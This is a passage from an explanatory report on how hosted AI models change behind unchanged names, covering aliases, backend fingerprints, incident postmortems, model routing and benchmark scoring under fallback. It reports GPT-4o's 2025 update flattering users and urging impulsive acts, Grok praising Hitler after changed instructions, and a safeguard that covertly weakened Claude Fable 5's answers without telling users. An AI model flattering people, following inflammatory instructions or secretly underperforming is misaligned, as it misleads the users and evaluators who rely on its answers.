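The log also includes cases where two names came to point to the same model. In September 2024 DeepSeek combined its chat and coding models, and both `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-coder` then pointed to V2.5. From August 2025 `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-reasoner` pointed to the same model, which only reasoned at length before answering when called as `deepseek-reasoner`.

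None of the ten releases was a silent update as defined earlier, because DeepSeek gave each one a version and a date. Customers could look up each release but could not decline it. The log contains no separate identifier for staying on V3-0324, for example, after V3.1 replaced it.

In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed `deepseek-chat` to an eleventh release, V4-Flash, and announced that it would retire the name on July 24. The new names included a version number, but they were not snapshots either. On July 31 DeepSeek replaced the model behind `deepseek-v4-flash` with a further-trained one of the same architecture and size. In September it retired that model and temporarily routed the name to V4.1 Flash. A customer who had used `deepseek-v4-flash` since April had therefore used three sets of weights by mid-September. The current name, `deepseek-flash`, has no version number, and DeepSeek upgraded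 the model behind it in October.

### 69,600 fingerprints

A provider that offers snapshots can still change how it runs them. For some years, OpenAI gave customers a partial view of these changes by returning a backend code with each API answer, in a field called `system_fingerprint`. *Create chat completion*, the API's reference page, suggests using this code to notice backend changes.

Developers soon found that the fingerprint changed too often to be of much help. In a 2024 forum post, *AI model fingerprints are not unique, making them fairly useless for tracking*, one developer described sending 100 requests to `gpt-4-turbo` and getting back four different fingerprints, the most common one 54 times. The developer later repeated the test on five dated model names, and every fingerprint was new.

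In their much larger survey, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 codes from two aliases and four snapshots between March 11 and May 10, 2026. They sent a fixed prompt in batches of 100 requests, with a fixed seed and a temperature of zero. Every request came from the same account and internet address in the United States, so nothing on the customer's side could explain a new code.

| Name | Type | Different codes | Share of the commonest code |
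|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4.1` | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | Snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| `gpt-4o` | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | Snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | Snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | Snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |

The last column shows that codes varied widely even within one snapshot. If pᵢ is the share of a snapshot's readings with code i, two readings picked at random match with probability Σpᵢ², which can't exceed the largest pᵢ. For the steadiest snapshot, the largest pᵢ is 18.8%, so two random readings differ at least 81% of the time. A developer who saw a new code therefore learned almost nothing about whether OpenAI had made an important change.

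The codes could still help to show which snapshot an alias pointed to, even though they were no use for checking whether the snapshot stayed the same. `gpt-4o` shared 121 codes with `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, or 94% of the snapshot's codes, and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots. According to OpenAI's documentation, `gpt-4o` did point to the August 2024 snapshot at the time. `gpt-4.1` likewise shared 156 codes with its own snapshot.

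The survey is good evidence that OpenAI runs a pinned snapshot in many different configurations and keeps changing them. Ristea and Mavroudis counted codes and did not compare answers, so the survey is not evidence that the snapshot's behaviour changed. If a new batch of identical servers is enough to change the code, most of the 163 codes for `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` may reflect changes that had no effect on users.

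Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names refers to a stable enough system, but their data don't establish this. They define a name as unstable when it leads to "materially different" configurations, and a count of codes can't show whether a difference is material. Their narrower conclusion, that the code can't serve as the fixed reference an auditor or a researcher needs, is sound.

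OpenAI has deprecated both `system_fingerprint` and the `seed` setting, and the newer Responses API doesn't return the fingerprint. GPT-6 Astra can use tools only through that API, so developers who build agents on the model don't get even this imperfect signal.

### What a developer can do

The first step is to pin a version, which takes some care because model names are inconsistent. The provider's page for the model is a better guide than the look of the identifier. On Azure, the customer also has to choose an upgrade policy, and can check the current version in the web portal or through the API. Pinning lasts only until the model is retired. OpenAI, for example, promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model.

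The second step is to log the `model` field in OpenAI's replies, which names the model that produced the answer. If the request used an alias for a dated snapshot, the field should contain the snapshot's name, so a change in the log would show when the alias moved. The field is less useful with newer names. In OpenAI's example, a request for `gpt-6-astra` returns `gpt-6-astra`, which would look the same after any change behind that name. The reply also gives the service tier, which is worth logging because it can differ from the one requested.

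A new classifier or new serving software won't appear in the log, so the third step is to keep a *regression test*, a fixed set of prompts with known good answers that the team reruns regularly. The choice of prompts matters more than their number. Suppose the clinic tested 20 letters picked at random from its 200, and a new classifier blocked only the four that mention an overdose. The test would have only about a 35% chance of including any of those four. If the team made sure to include one, the test would catch the problem on its first run after the change.

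Each prompt needs several runs, because a single different answer may be noise. Customers can't avoid these repeated runs with GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI doesn't let them set its temperature or see the probabilities of its tokens. A team can record how often each prompt passes when it first adopts the snapshot, and investigate if the rate later falls by more than it normally varies. The test is worth running on a schedule as well as after announcements, because the providers don't promise notice of every change that can affect answers.

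The team should also save the original answers and keep the test on its own systems. Once a provider retires a snapshot, nobody outside the company can generate those answers again, and the provider can withdraw its testing tools too. OpenAI let customers build such tests on its Evals platform. In June 2026 it announced that the platform would close on November 30, eleven days before the planned shutdown of the original GPT-5 snapshots. Customers would have needed the tests at that point to compare the old model with its replacement.

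## What has changed while the name stayed the same?

The clinic is invented, but real providers have changed most layers of their services without changing the names. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 are unusually well documented because the companies published their own accounts. OpenAI changed the weights, xAI changed the instructions, and Anthropic had faulty servers in one case and changed product settings in another.

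### GPT-4o and flattery

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI gave GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, new weights. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, stoked their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

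The cause was a set of changes to how OpenAI trained the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

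OpenAI released the new version after its standard evaluations looked good and a small group of test users liked it. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. In terms of the behavioural definition, OpenAI's prompts and measures did not capture the change that mattered.

OpenAI saw that something was wrong by Sunday, April 27, and edited the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old weights, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, a "GPT-4o" user could have been served the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a different prompt, and the old weights again. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that users could not tell which version they had, and that researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

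OpenAI gave no advance notice, because it expected the update to be "fairly subtle". An entry dated April 25 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described GPT-4o as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Nobody could have recognized the flattery from that description. The entry has a date but no version name, so the update counts as silent under the earlier definition. OpenAI later accepted that its notes contained too little information. In August 2024 it had told users that it would like to explain exactly how GPT-4o's answers had changed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem.

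OpenAI quickly published a short explanation on April 29 and a fuller one on May 2, eight days after the rollout began. The flattery was easy to see, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that AI experts and former executives had joined users in raising concerns.

The effect on API customers depended on which identifier they used. Dated snapshots of GPT-4o kept their old weights. Plain `gpt-4o` did too, because it still pointed to the August 2024 snapshot, according to a post in the OpenAI forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*. The alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` followed the model in ChatGPT. Willison (2025) had called this alias risky to build on a month before the update, in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, because it tended to change without warning. The April 25 entry doesn't mention the API, so it is unclear whether the alias received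 the flattering version.

Sometimes a provider catches such a problem before its users do. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new o4-mini snapshot less than a week after deploying it because its automated monitoring had detected more content flags. That kind of monitoring would probably not have caught flattery, which need not contain anything a content filter looks for.

### Grok's instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI runs its model Grok as a bot on the social network X, where it replies publicly to posts that tag it. In 2025 xAI blamed changes to the bot's instructions for three scandals.

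In February, Grok briefly censored some sources, which xAI attributed to an unauthorized change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. At about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, someone again changed the system prompt without authorization, this time to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One user had asked about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

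xAI explained the May incident within about two days. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. A promise to give notice of changes could not have helped, because xAI had not approved this one. The company promised stricter review, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its system prompts on GitHub.

The published prompts were of some use in July, because anyone could read changes to them. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend, xAI changed the prompts to tell Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. But xAI later blamed what followed on text that came from outside the published prompts.

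On the night of July 7, an update to the software around xAI's Grok chatbot added a set of old instructions that xAI had meant to discard. Over the next 16 hours, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", until xAI switched off its replies. By removing instructions and testing the results, xAI traced the behavior to three lines. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces them. One told Grok to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, so when the post was extremist, the reply often was too. xAI posted this explanation late on July 11, four days after the update.

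The public record did not contain those instructions. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noted that a line xAI had blamed never appeared in the history of its published prompts, and that xAI was updating the collection by hand. He recommended automatic publication, but that would help only if xAI published the final text that reaches the model, because the July fault was in software that added instructions to the prompt.

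In its apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". It also said that no other service using a Grok model had the problem, so a developer who called Grok through the API with a different system prompt should have noticed nothing.

"Independent" is too strong, though, because instructions affect an answer only through the weights, and a model with different training might have ignored or refused these ones. Czopek concludes that Grok's training probably contributed. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* adds that Grok 4 looked up Musk's posts when asked about contested subjects, which xAI said it would correct in the model itself. The old instructions explain why the behavior began on July 7 but only partly explain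 why the model followed them.

### Three faults on Anthropic's servers

In August and early September 2025, Claude users complained of poor or inconsistent answers. Anthropic eventually found three overlapping bugs, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes:

- A routing error involving the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) affected Claude Sonnet 4. In the worst hour, on August 31, it reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.
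- A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips caused errors in generating tokens. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2.
- A fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, disrupted the step that picks out the highest-scoring tokens. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

These bugs affected API customers who had pinned a snapshot, because their requests could still be sent to a faulty machine. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the API among the affected services, alongside the Claude app and Claude Code.

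The problem was hard to recognize because the bugs had different symptoms and affected different machines at different rates. Suppose a customer tested 20 prompts during the worst hour, and each request had an independent 16% chance of meeting the routing error. The test would have had a 97% chance of including at least one affected request. At a rate of 1%, the chance would have been only 18%, and an affected request could still have returned an acceptable answer.

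According to the log, the earliest bug began on August 5 and its effect grew from August 29. Anthropic opened a public incident in early September, gave its first explanation on September 9, and credited detailed user reports with helping it find the bugs. It published the full postmortem on September 17, which was 43 days after the first bug began. Anthropic could not have given notice of faults it didn't know about, but it could have told customers sooner that something might be wrong.

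Anthropic also stated that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, which addressed a suspicion about its motives. But a customer with corrupted output had much the same problem whether the cause was a bug or a decision to save money.

The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code against a known correct result. His criticism is valid for the compiler fault, because picking the highest-scoring tokens has a single correct result, unlike most language model answers. A test of that step alone could have found the error without having to separate it from ordinary variation.

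### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. The software around the model, which programmers call a *harness*, supplies the instructions, decides how much of the conversation to send, and lets the model read files and run commands. From early March 2026 users complained that the agent had become worse. On April 23 Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

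| Change | Began | Ended | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Prompt that limited the length of answers | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

*Reasoning effort* is a setting for how long the model thinks before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic made medium effort the default after its tests showed that medium was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent. When users complained, Anthropic added startup reminders and made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the old default after 34 days and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

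Users got better notice of the effort change than of any other change in these four cases. Anthropic explained its reasons in a dialog inside Claude Code, and a spokesperson said the public changelog also listed the change. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that many users still complained that Anthropic had not drawn attention to it. Nolan adds that Pro subscribers could not, at that time, change the default in the desktop app or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

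The caching bug began as an attempt to save time and money. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the reasons for earlier choices remain available at later steps. Anthropic caches recently processed text to make the next request cheaper, and clears the cache after a period of inactivity. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, its text would have to be processed again anyway, so Anthropic decided to drop the old reasoning once, when the user came back.

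At every turn for the rest of the session, the software dropped the model's record of why it was doing the work. The model kept working without that record, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. Because the text kept changing, the cache stopped matching, and Anthropic believes this used up customers' usage allowances faster than expected.

The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments hid it when engineers tried to reproduce it, and the engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic called idle sessions a "corner case", but Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

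Anthropic introduced the length limit with Opus 4.7, which was wordier than its predecessor. A new line in the system prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing individual lines from the prompt, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the limit in place. Anthropic immediately withdrew the line.

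The 3% figure comes from one evaluation of one change, so it doesn't measure the whole decline. Anthropic published no figure for the caching bug. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. The two numbers measure different things, and users affected by the caching bug could well have seen a much larger decline than 3%.

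Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, published the most detailed outside analysis. It covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. She found that Claude used to read several files before making a change but had begun editing much sooner, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that she had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had hidden the full reasoning from view without reducing it. The symptoms she described fit Anthropic's later explanation well, except that she dated the start of the shift to late February, before the first of Anthropic's three changes. Another possible cause is a feature from early February that let Opus 4.6 set its own amount of reasoning.

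Anthropic's full explanation came 50 days after the effort change and four weeks after the caching bug began. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, the company had first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and some users said they felt "gaslit". Anthropic denied that it had lacked transparency and pointed to its postmortem. It had started investigating in early March, but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its evaluations did not reproduce the problems.

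Customers who called the API directly saw no change, because they set the reasoning effort, write the system prompts and manage the conversation history themselves. But Anthropic lists its Agent SDK, a toolkit that developers use to build their own agents, among the affected products. A developer using it could therefore have chosen a fixed model and still received worse results.

### What the companies promised afterwards

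Only OpenAI promised notice. It committed to announcing every update to the models in ChatGPT, "subtle" or not, and to explaining known limitations. It has partly kept that promise. In January 2026 it announced a new system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality, a change that many companies would not have mentioned. But its announcements of the February and March 2026 updates to the Instant models describe improvements and no limitations.

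OpenAI's release notes also show a gap in the promise. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning at its Standard and Light settings, and mistakenly reduced it at the Extended setting too. OpenAI first mentioned this in the notes on February 4, when it corrected the mistake. OpenAI could argue that it had changed a setting rather than updated a model. For 25 days, people who had chosen Extended got less reasoning than before and could not learn why from the notes.

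xAI's main promise was to let the public see its prompts. Outsiders can use published prompts to check a company's explanation, as Willison did, but they learn of a change only if they go and look. After the July incident xAI again promised to publish the bot's new prompt, this time after deleting the old instructions and reworking the system.

Anthropic promised better detection both times. In September 2025 it committed to more sensitive evaluations, run in more places, and to better tools for investigating users' reports. About six months later its evaluations missed the caching bug, although that was a fault in a product and not in the servers. Its promises in April 2026 were more specific:

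- Test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, and measure the effect of individual lines.
- Release any change that might reduce intelligence gradually, after a trial period and broader tests.
- Have more of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public.

Anthropic also opened an account on X to explain its product decisions, but it did not promise to announce every new system prompt. One commenter quoted by InfoQ had asked for such announcements, objecting that published benchmark results are misleading if the company has since changed the prompt used in the tests.

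Customers need a promise of detection as well as notice, because a company can announce a new default or a new set of weights in advance, but not a bug or an employee's unauthorized edit. Even the announcement of a planned change can leave out effects the company hasn't recognized. OpenAI could have told every user about the April 2025 update a month ahead and still not have mentioned flattery, because it hadn't recognized the problem. None of the three companies stated how large a change in behaviour would trigger either promise.

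### "The model did not change"

The name stayed the same in all four cases, and so, presumably, did the lineage. The other criteria give these results:

| Case | Weights | Configuration | Behaviour | Effect on a pinned API snapshot | Time to full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Different | Different | Different | None | 8 days |
| Grok, July 2025 | Same, by xAI's account | Different | Different | None, by xAI's account | 4 days |
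| Anthropic's servers, 2025 | Same | Different | Different for some requests | Worse answers for some requests | 43 days |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Same | Different | Different for many users | None | 50 days |

A promise to keep the weights fixed would have covered only the GPT-4o update. OpenAI kept the weights fixed for developers who had chosen a dated snapshot, so pinning worked in that case. Pinning could not have prevented the server bugs, and people who used ChatGPT, Grok on X or Claude Code could not pin the parts that changed.

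The companies explained the first two cases in about a week or less and the last two in six or seven weeks. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but how easy the faults were to see may explain the difference. Flattery and praise for Hitler were obvious in a single answer. Anthropic's faults affected different groups at different times, and each bad answer looked like one a working model sometimes gives. Customers therefore need a measured noise floor most for partial changes.

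In the Claude Code case, Willison wrote that the models "were not to blame" and, in the same post, that the complaints had a real basis. Both statements were fair, because the weights were the same but users were complaining about the agent's work. Knowing whether the weights have changed still helps engineers locate the fault, and if they haven't changed, API customers' own tests probably remain valid. But a company misleads people when it offers unchanged weights as evidence that nothing is wrong.

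A more useful reply would help customers find the faulty outputs. Suppose a company used Sonnet 4 to summarize thousands of records in late August 2025. Knowing that the weights never changed would not help it decide which summaries to check. Anthropic's log lists the models and dates, which narrows the search, but not the individual requests that went wrong, so the company would have to recheck every summary from those weeks.

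## Is it still the same model when another model answers some requests?

In the four cases above, a name generally led to one model at a time, even when that model was faulty or badly instructed. A provider can also split the requests sent to one name between two or more models, either by routing them in advance or by falling back to another model when the first declines. Different weights then answer some of the customer's requests. The practical significance depends on how many requests go to another model, which ones they are, and whether the customer can tell.

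### Four reasons to switch models

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, the name covered a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them. It based this choice on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools needed, and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI said it would keep training the router on signals such as when users switched models themselves. The same question could therefore go to a different model a month later, even if neither model's weights had changed. The router broke down for part of the first day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

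In September 2025, ChatGPT users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering some of their messages. OpenAI had begun testing a second kind of router, which sent sensitive and emotional messages to a model OpenAI considered better suited to them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch applied message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. People attached to GPT-4o probably had more emotional conversations than other users, so they may have lost their chosen model in the exchanges they valued most.

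A provider may also switch models when it suspects misuse. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's most capable model for cybersecurity and announced new safeguards. A week later, a paying user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, felt that the agent had suddenly become slower and different. The user turned on detailed logs and posted one in *Ask HN* (2026) with `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` in the `model` field. A bug had apparently caused OpenAI's systems to flag some people by mistake. The log is good evidence that the switch happened and that the user learned of it only by looking, but it can't show how many people were affected.

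OpenAI handled suspicious requests differently for GPT-5.6. While the extra safety check mentioned earlier runs, the user may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI says Codex will not silently switch models "through this control", which leaves open whether it could do so in another way.

The last reason is a usage limit, as when GPT-5.4 mini takes over from GPT-5.4 Thinking. This switch doesn't depend on the content of the request, so the same question could go to different models at different times of day. Customers can look for content-based routing by repeating their own prompts, but a test on a fresh account will miss anything that depends on an account's history, including some safety measures. For example, after a run of flagged requests, OpenAI may temporarily apply its extra check to everything an account sends to certain models.

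### What happened with Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights under two names. According to its *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with additional safeguards.

In its launch post, Anthropic said classifiers would pass requests from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, on three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). It said it would tell users every time this happened. It also said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

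The launch post did not list a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic described in the 319-page system card. It applied to requests about developing frontier models, such as building the systems used to train them or designing AI chips. Anthropic has since replaced that description, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original. Fable 5 would go on answering these requests itself, less effectively, and Anthropic would not tell the user. The card gave three examples of how:

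- changing the prompt;
- using *steering vectors*, which adjust the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction;
- *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, which trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest alone.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The affected share of those organizations' own traffic could be much higher. If 0.1% of organizations sent 0.1% of the traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the safeguard would have weakened about 30% of their answers.

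The revised card describes the original safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. Neither description quantifies how much worse the answers became in the version Anthropic released.

Some news coverage confused this safeguard with fallback. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Fable 5 would default to a less capable model, although the original card explicitly ruled this out. The difference matters because a customer can detect fallback by logging which model answered. With the hidden safeguard, the logged model would always have been Fable 5, even where Anthropic used fine-tuning and the weights differed slightly from those behind Fable 5's other answers.

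Criticism began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the hidden limit on his access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said such "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would advance anyway and power would become more concentrated.

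Anthropic reversed the policy on June 10, a day after the launch. It apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, while API customers would get a refusal with a reason. It revised the system card on June 11 and recorded the change in the card's changelog. This addressed the secrecy but not Howard's objection, because the restriction remained. Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, and that it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips.

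### What a developer sees now

In Claude's apps, fallback to a second model is on by default. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and the conversation stays on the second model until the user switches back. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. If users turn automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead.

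On the API, by contrast, no second model answers a refused request unless the developer has asked for one, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains. A refused request returns a successful response, not an error, with `stop_reason` set to "refusal". Another field usually gives the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". If the refusal comes before any output, the content is empty.

A developer can ask for fallback by adding a `fallbacks` setting to the request. The value "default" works like an alias: Anthropic chooses the second model, and its choice can change over time. The developer can instead name up to three models, which works like pinning. A team that has pinned Fable 5 but uses the default fallback has left part of its service unpinned.

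The response's `model` field then identifies the model that produced the answer, a marker in the content shows where one model took over from another, and a usage record lists every attempt. When an answer is streamed piece by piece, Fable 5 can write the beginning and Opus 4.8 can continue from there, so a single answer may come from two models.

A developer who looks only for the marker will miss some fallbacks. After one refusal, Anthropic sends later requests in that conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. Those responses contain no marker because Fable 5 never declined the requests, but the `model` field and the usage record still identify the second model. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that statistics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever fallback occurs. They also advise developers to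 set the fallback on every request, because it can't be set for a whole account and features such as a "retry" button often build their own requests.

Abraham and Bucknall found that providers don't reveal a request's route. This record is a partial exception because it identifies the model, though not the machine. Only a classifier's refusal triggers this kind of fallback. If Fable 5 is overloaded, the customer gets an error, so this feature could not have switched the clinic to an untested model at busy hours.

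### Three scores for one name

Estimates of how often Fable 5 fell back vary widely because they measure different things. The table combines figures from Anthropic and from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch about outside organizations that tried to test the model.

| Fallback or refusal rate | Measured on | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | User sessions around launch | Anthropic |
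| About 8% | Tasks in a general index of AI ability | Artificial Analysis |
| 20.9% | Trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test | Anthropic |
| About 35% | Tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | The test's evaluators |
| Nearly 100% | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Vals AI |

The session figure is particularly hard to convert into a share of answers because a session may be a single question or a long conversation, and one flagged message can move the rest of a long conversation to Opus.

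Evaluators had to decide what to do with the tasks that Fable 5 did not complete alone. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks. The main model answers 950 of them and gets 760 right. A classifier flags the other 50, or 5%, and a weaker model gets 30 of those right. There are three reasonable ways to score the result:

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Include the fallback answers | (760 + 30) / 1,000 | 79% |
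| Count refusals as failures | 760 / 1,000 | 76% |
| Use untouched tasks only | 760 / 950 | 80% |

A rival that scored 78% on all 1,000 tasks would be behind under the first method and ahead under the second. The third method allows no comparison until someone rescores the rival on the same 950 tasks, because the flagged tasks may be harder or easier than the rest.

If f is the share of flagged tasks, a is the main model's accuracy on the others, and b is the weaker model's accuracy on the flagged ones, the first score is (1 − f)a + fb and the second is (1 − f)a. The scores differ by fb, which can't exceed f. With 5% of tasks flagged, the choice of method can change the overall score by at most 5 points. In a subject where the classifier flags almost everything, the choice can change that subject's score by almost 100 points.

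Vals AI published Fable 5's scores both with fallback answers included and with refusals counted as failures. Counting refusals as failures barely changed the overall score, which went from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. The overall score is therefore little use to someone choosing a model for a chemistry course.

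Artificial Analysis included the fallback answers in its score and ranked Fable 5 first. Agents' Last Exam reported separate pass rates for Fable 5, with 22.8% on tasks it completed alone, 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a simple average over tasks, Opus worked on only about 15% of them, so the 35% in the first table probably counts something different.

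Anthropic could run a comparison that outsiders could not, because it had Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 without the additional safeguards. On Terminal-Bench, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8 scored 84.3%, and Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%. If Fable 5 matched Mythos 5's average in the 79.1% of trials without a fallback, it must have scored only about 70% in the rest, well below Opus 4.8's average. The flagged tasks may have been unusually hard, or Opus 4.8 may have done worse when it took over partway through a task. Either way, mixing the two models' published averages would not give a reliable estimate of the blended score.

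Evaluators can also accidentally count refusals as failures. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains Inspect, a widely used program for testing models. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that, without a fallback, a refused task typically scores zero and looks the same as a task the model failed. Inspect can record every fallback or stop with an error when a refusal occurs, but the evaluator has to turn these options on. Inspect's fallback option works only with Anthropic's own API, so running the same test through Amazon's Bedrock could give the same weights a lower score.

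The first of the three scores suits customers who use fallback, the second suits API customers who haven't set it up, and the third comes closest to describing the weights. Readers can calculate all three if the evaluator publishes the share of tasks that were flagged and separate results for flagged and unflagged tasks.

### The case for hiding a safeguard

None of these methods would have worked with the hidden safeguard, because evaluators could not have identified the affected tasks. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained why it hid the safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these must be robust, which takes time. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives.

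The argument is somewhat persuasive. Someone who sees a refusal can reword the request and tell whether each new attempt worked, but it's hard to tell whether a mediocre answer means that a safeguard intervened or that the problem was just hard. Anthropic also told Goldman that making the safeguards visible might mean more false positives for ordinary users while the company refined its classifiers.

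But honest customers are just as uncertain as attackers about whether the safeguard has weakened an answer. If a research group had tested whether Fable 5 could write software for training large models, it would have measured the weakened answers and concluded that the model was bad at this work. The published result would have understated how much AI can speed up AI development, which governments and safety researchers want to know. Even a customer the safeguard never affected could not have ruled it out as the cause of a poor answer.

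Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* makes a broader case for disclosure, arguing that companies should take guarantees about how they run a model as seriously as their published rules for how it should behave. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's rules for Claude, says that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Anthropic plausibly broke that rule on Claude's behalf by changing the model while it ran.

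A company can disclose that a safeguard exists, that it has acted on a particular request, or exactly what triggers it. Anthropic disclosed in its system card that the safeguard exists, but withheld whether it had acted on a particular request. The argument that disclosure helps people probe a safeguard is strongest for the exact trigger. Customers rarely need that detail, but they can't interpret an answer without knowing whether a safeguard has acted on their request.

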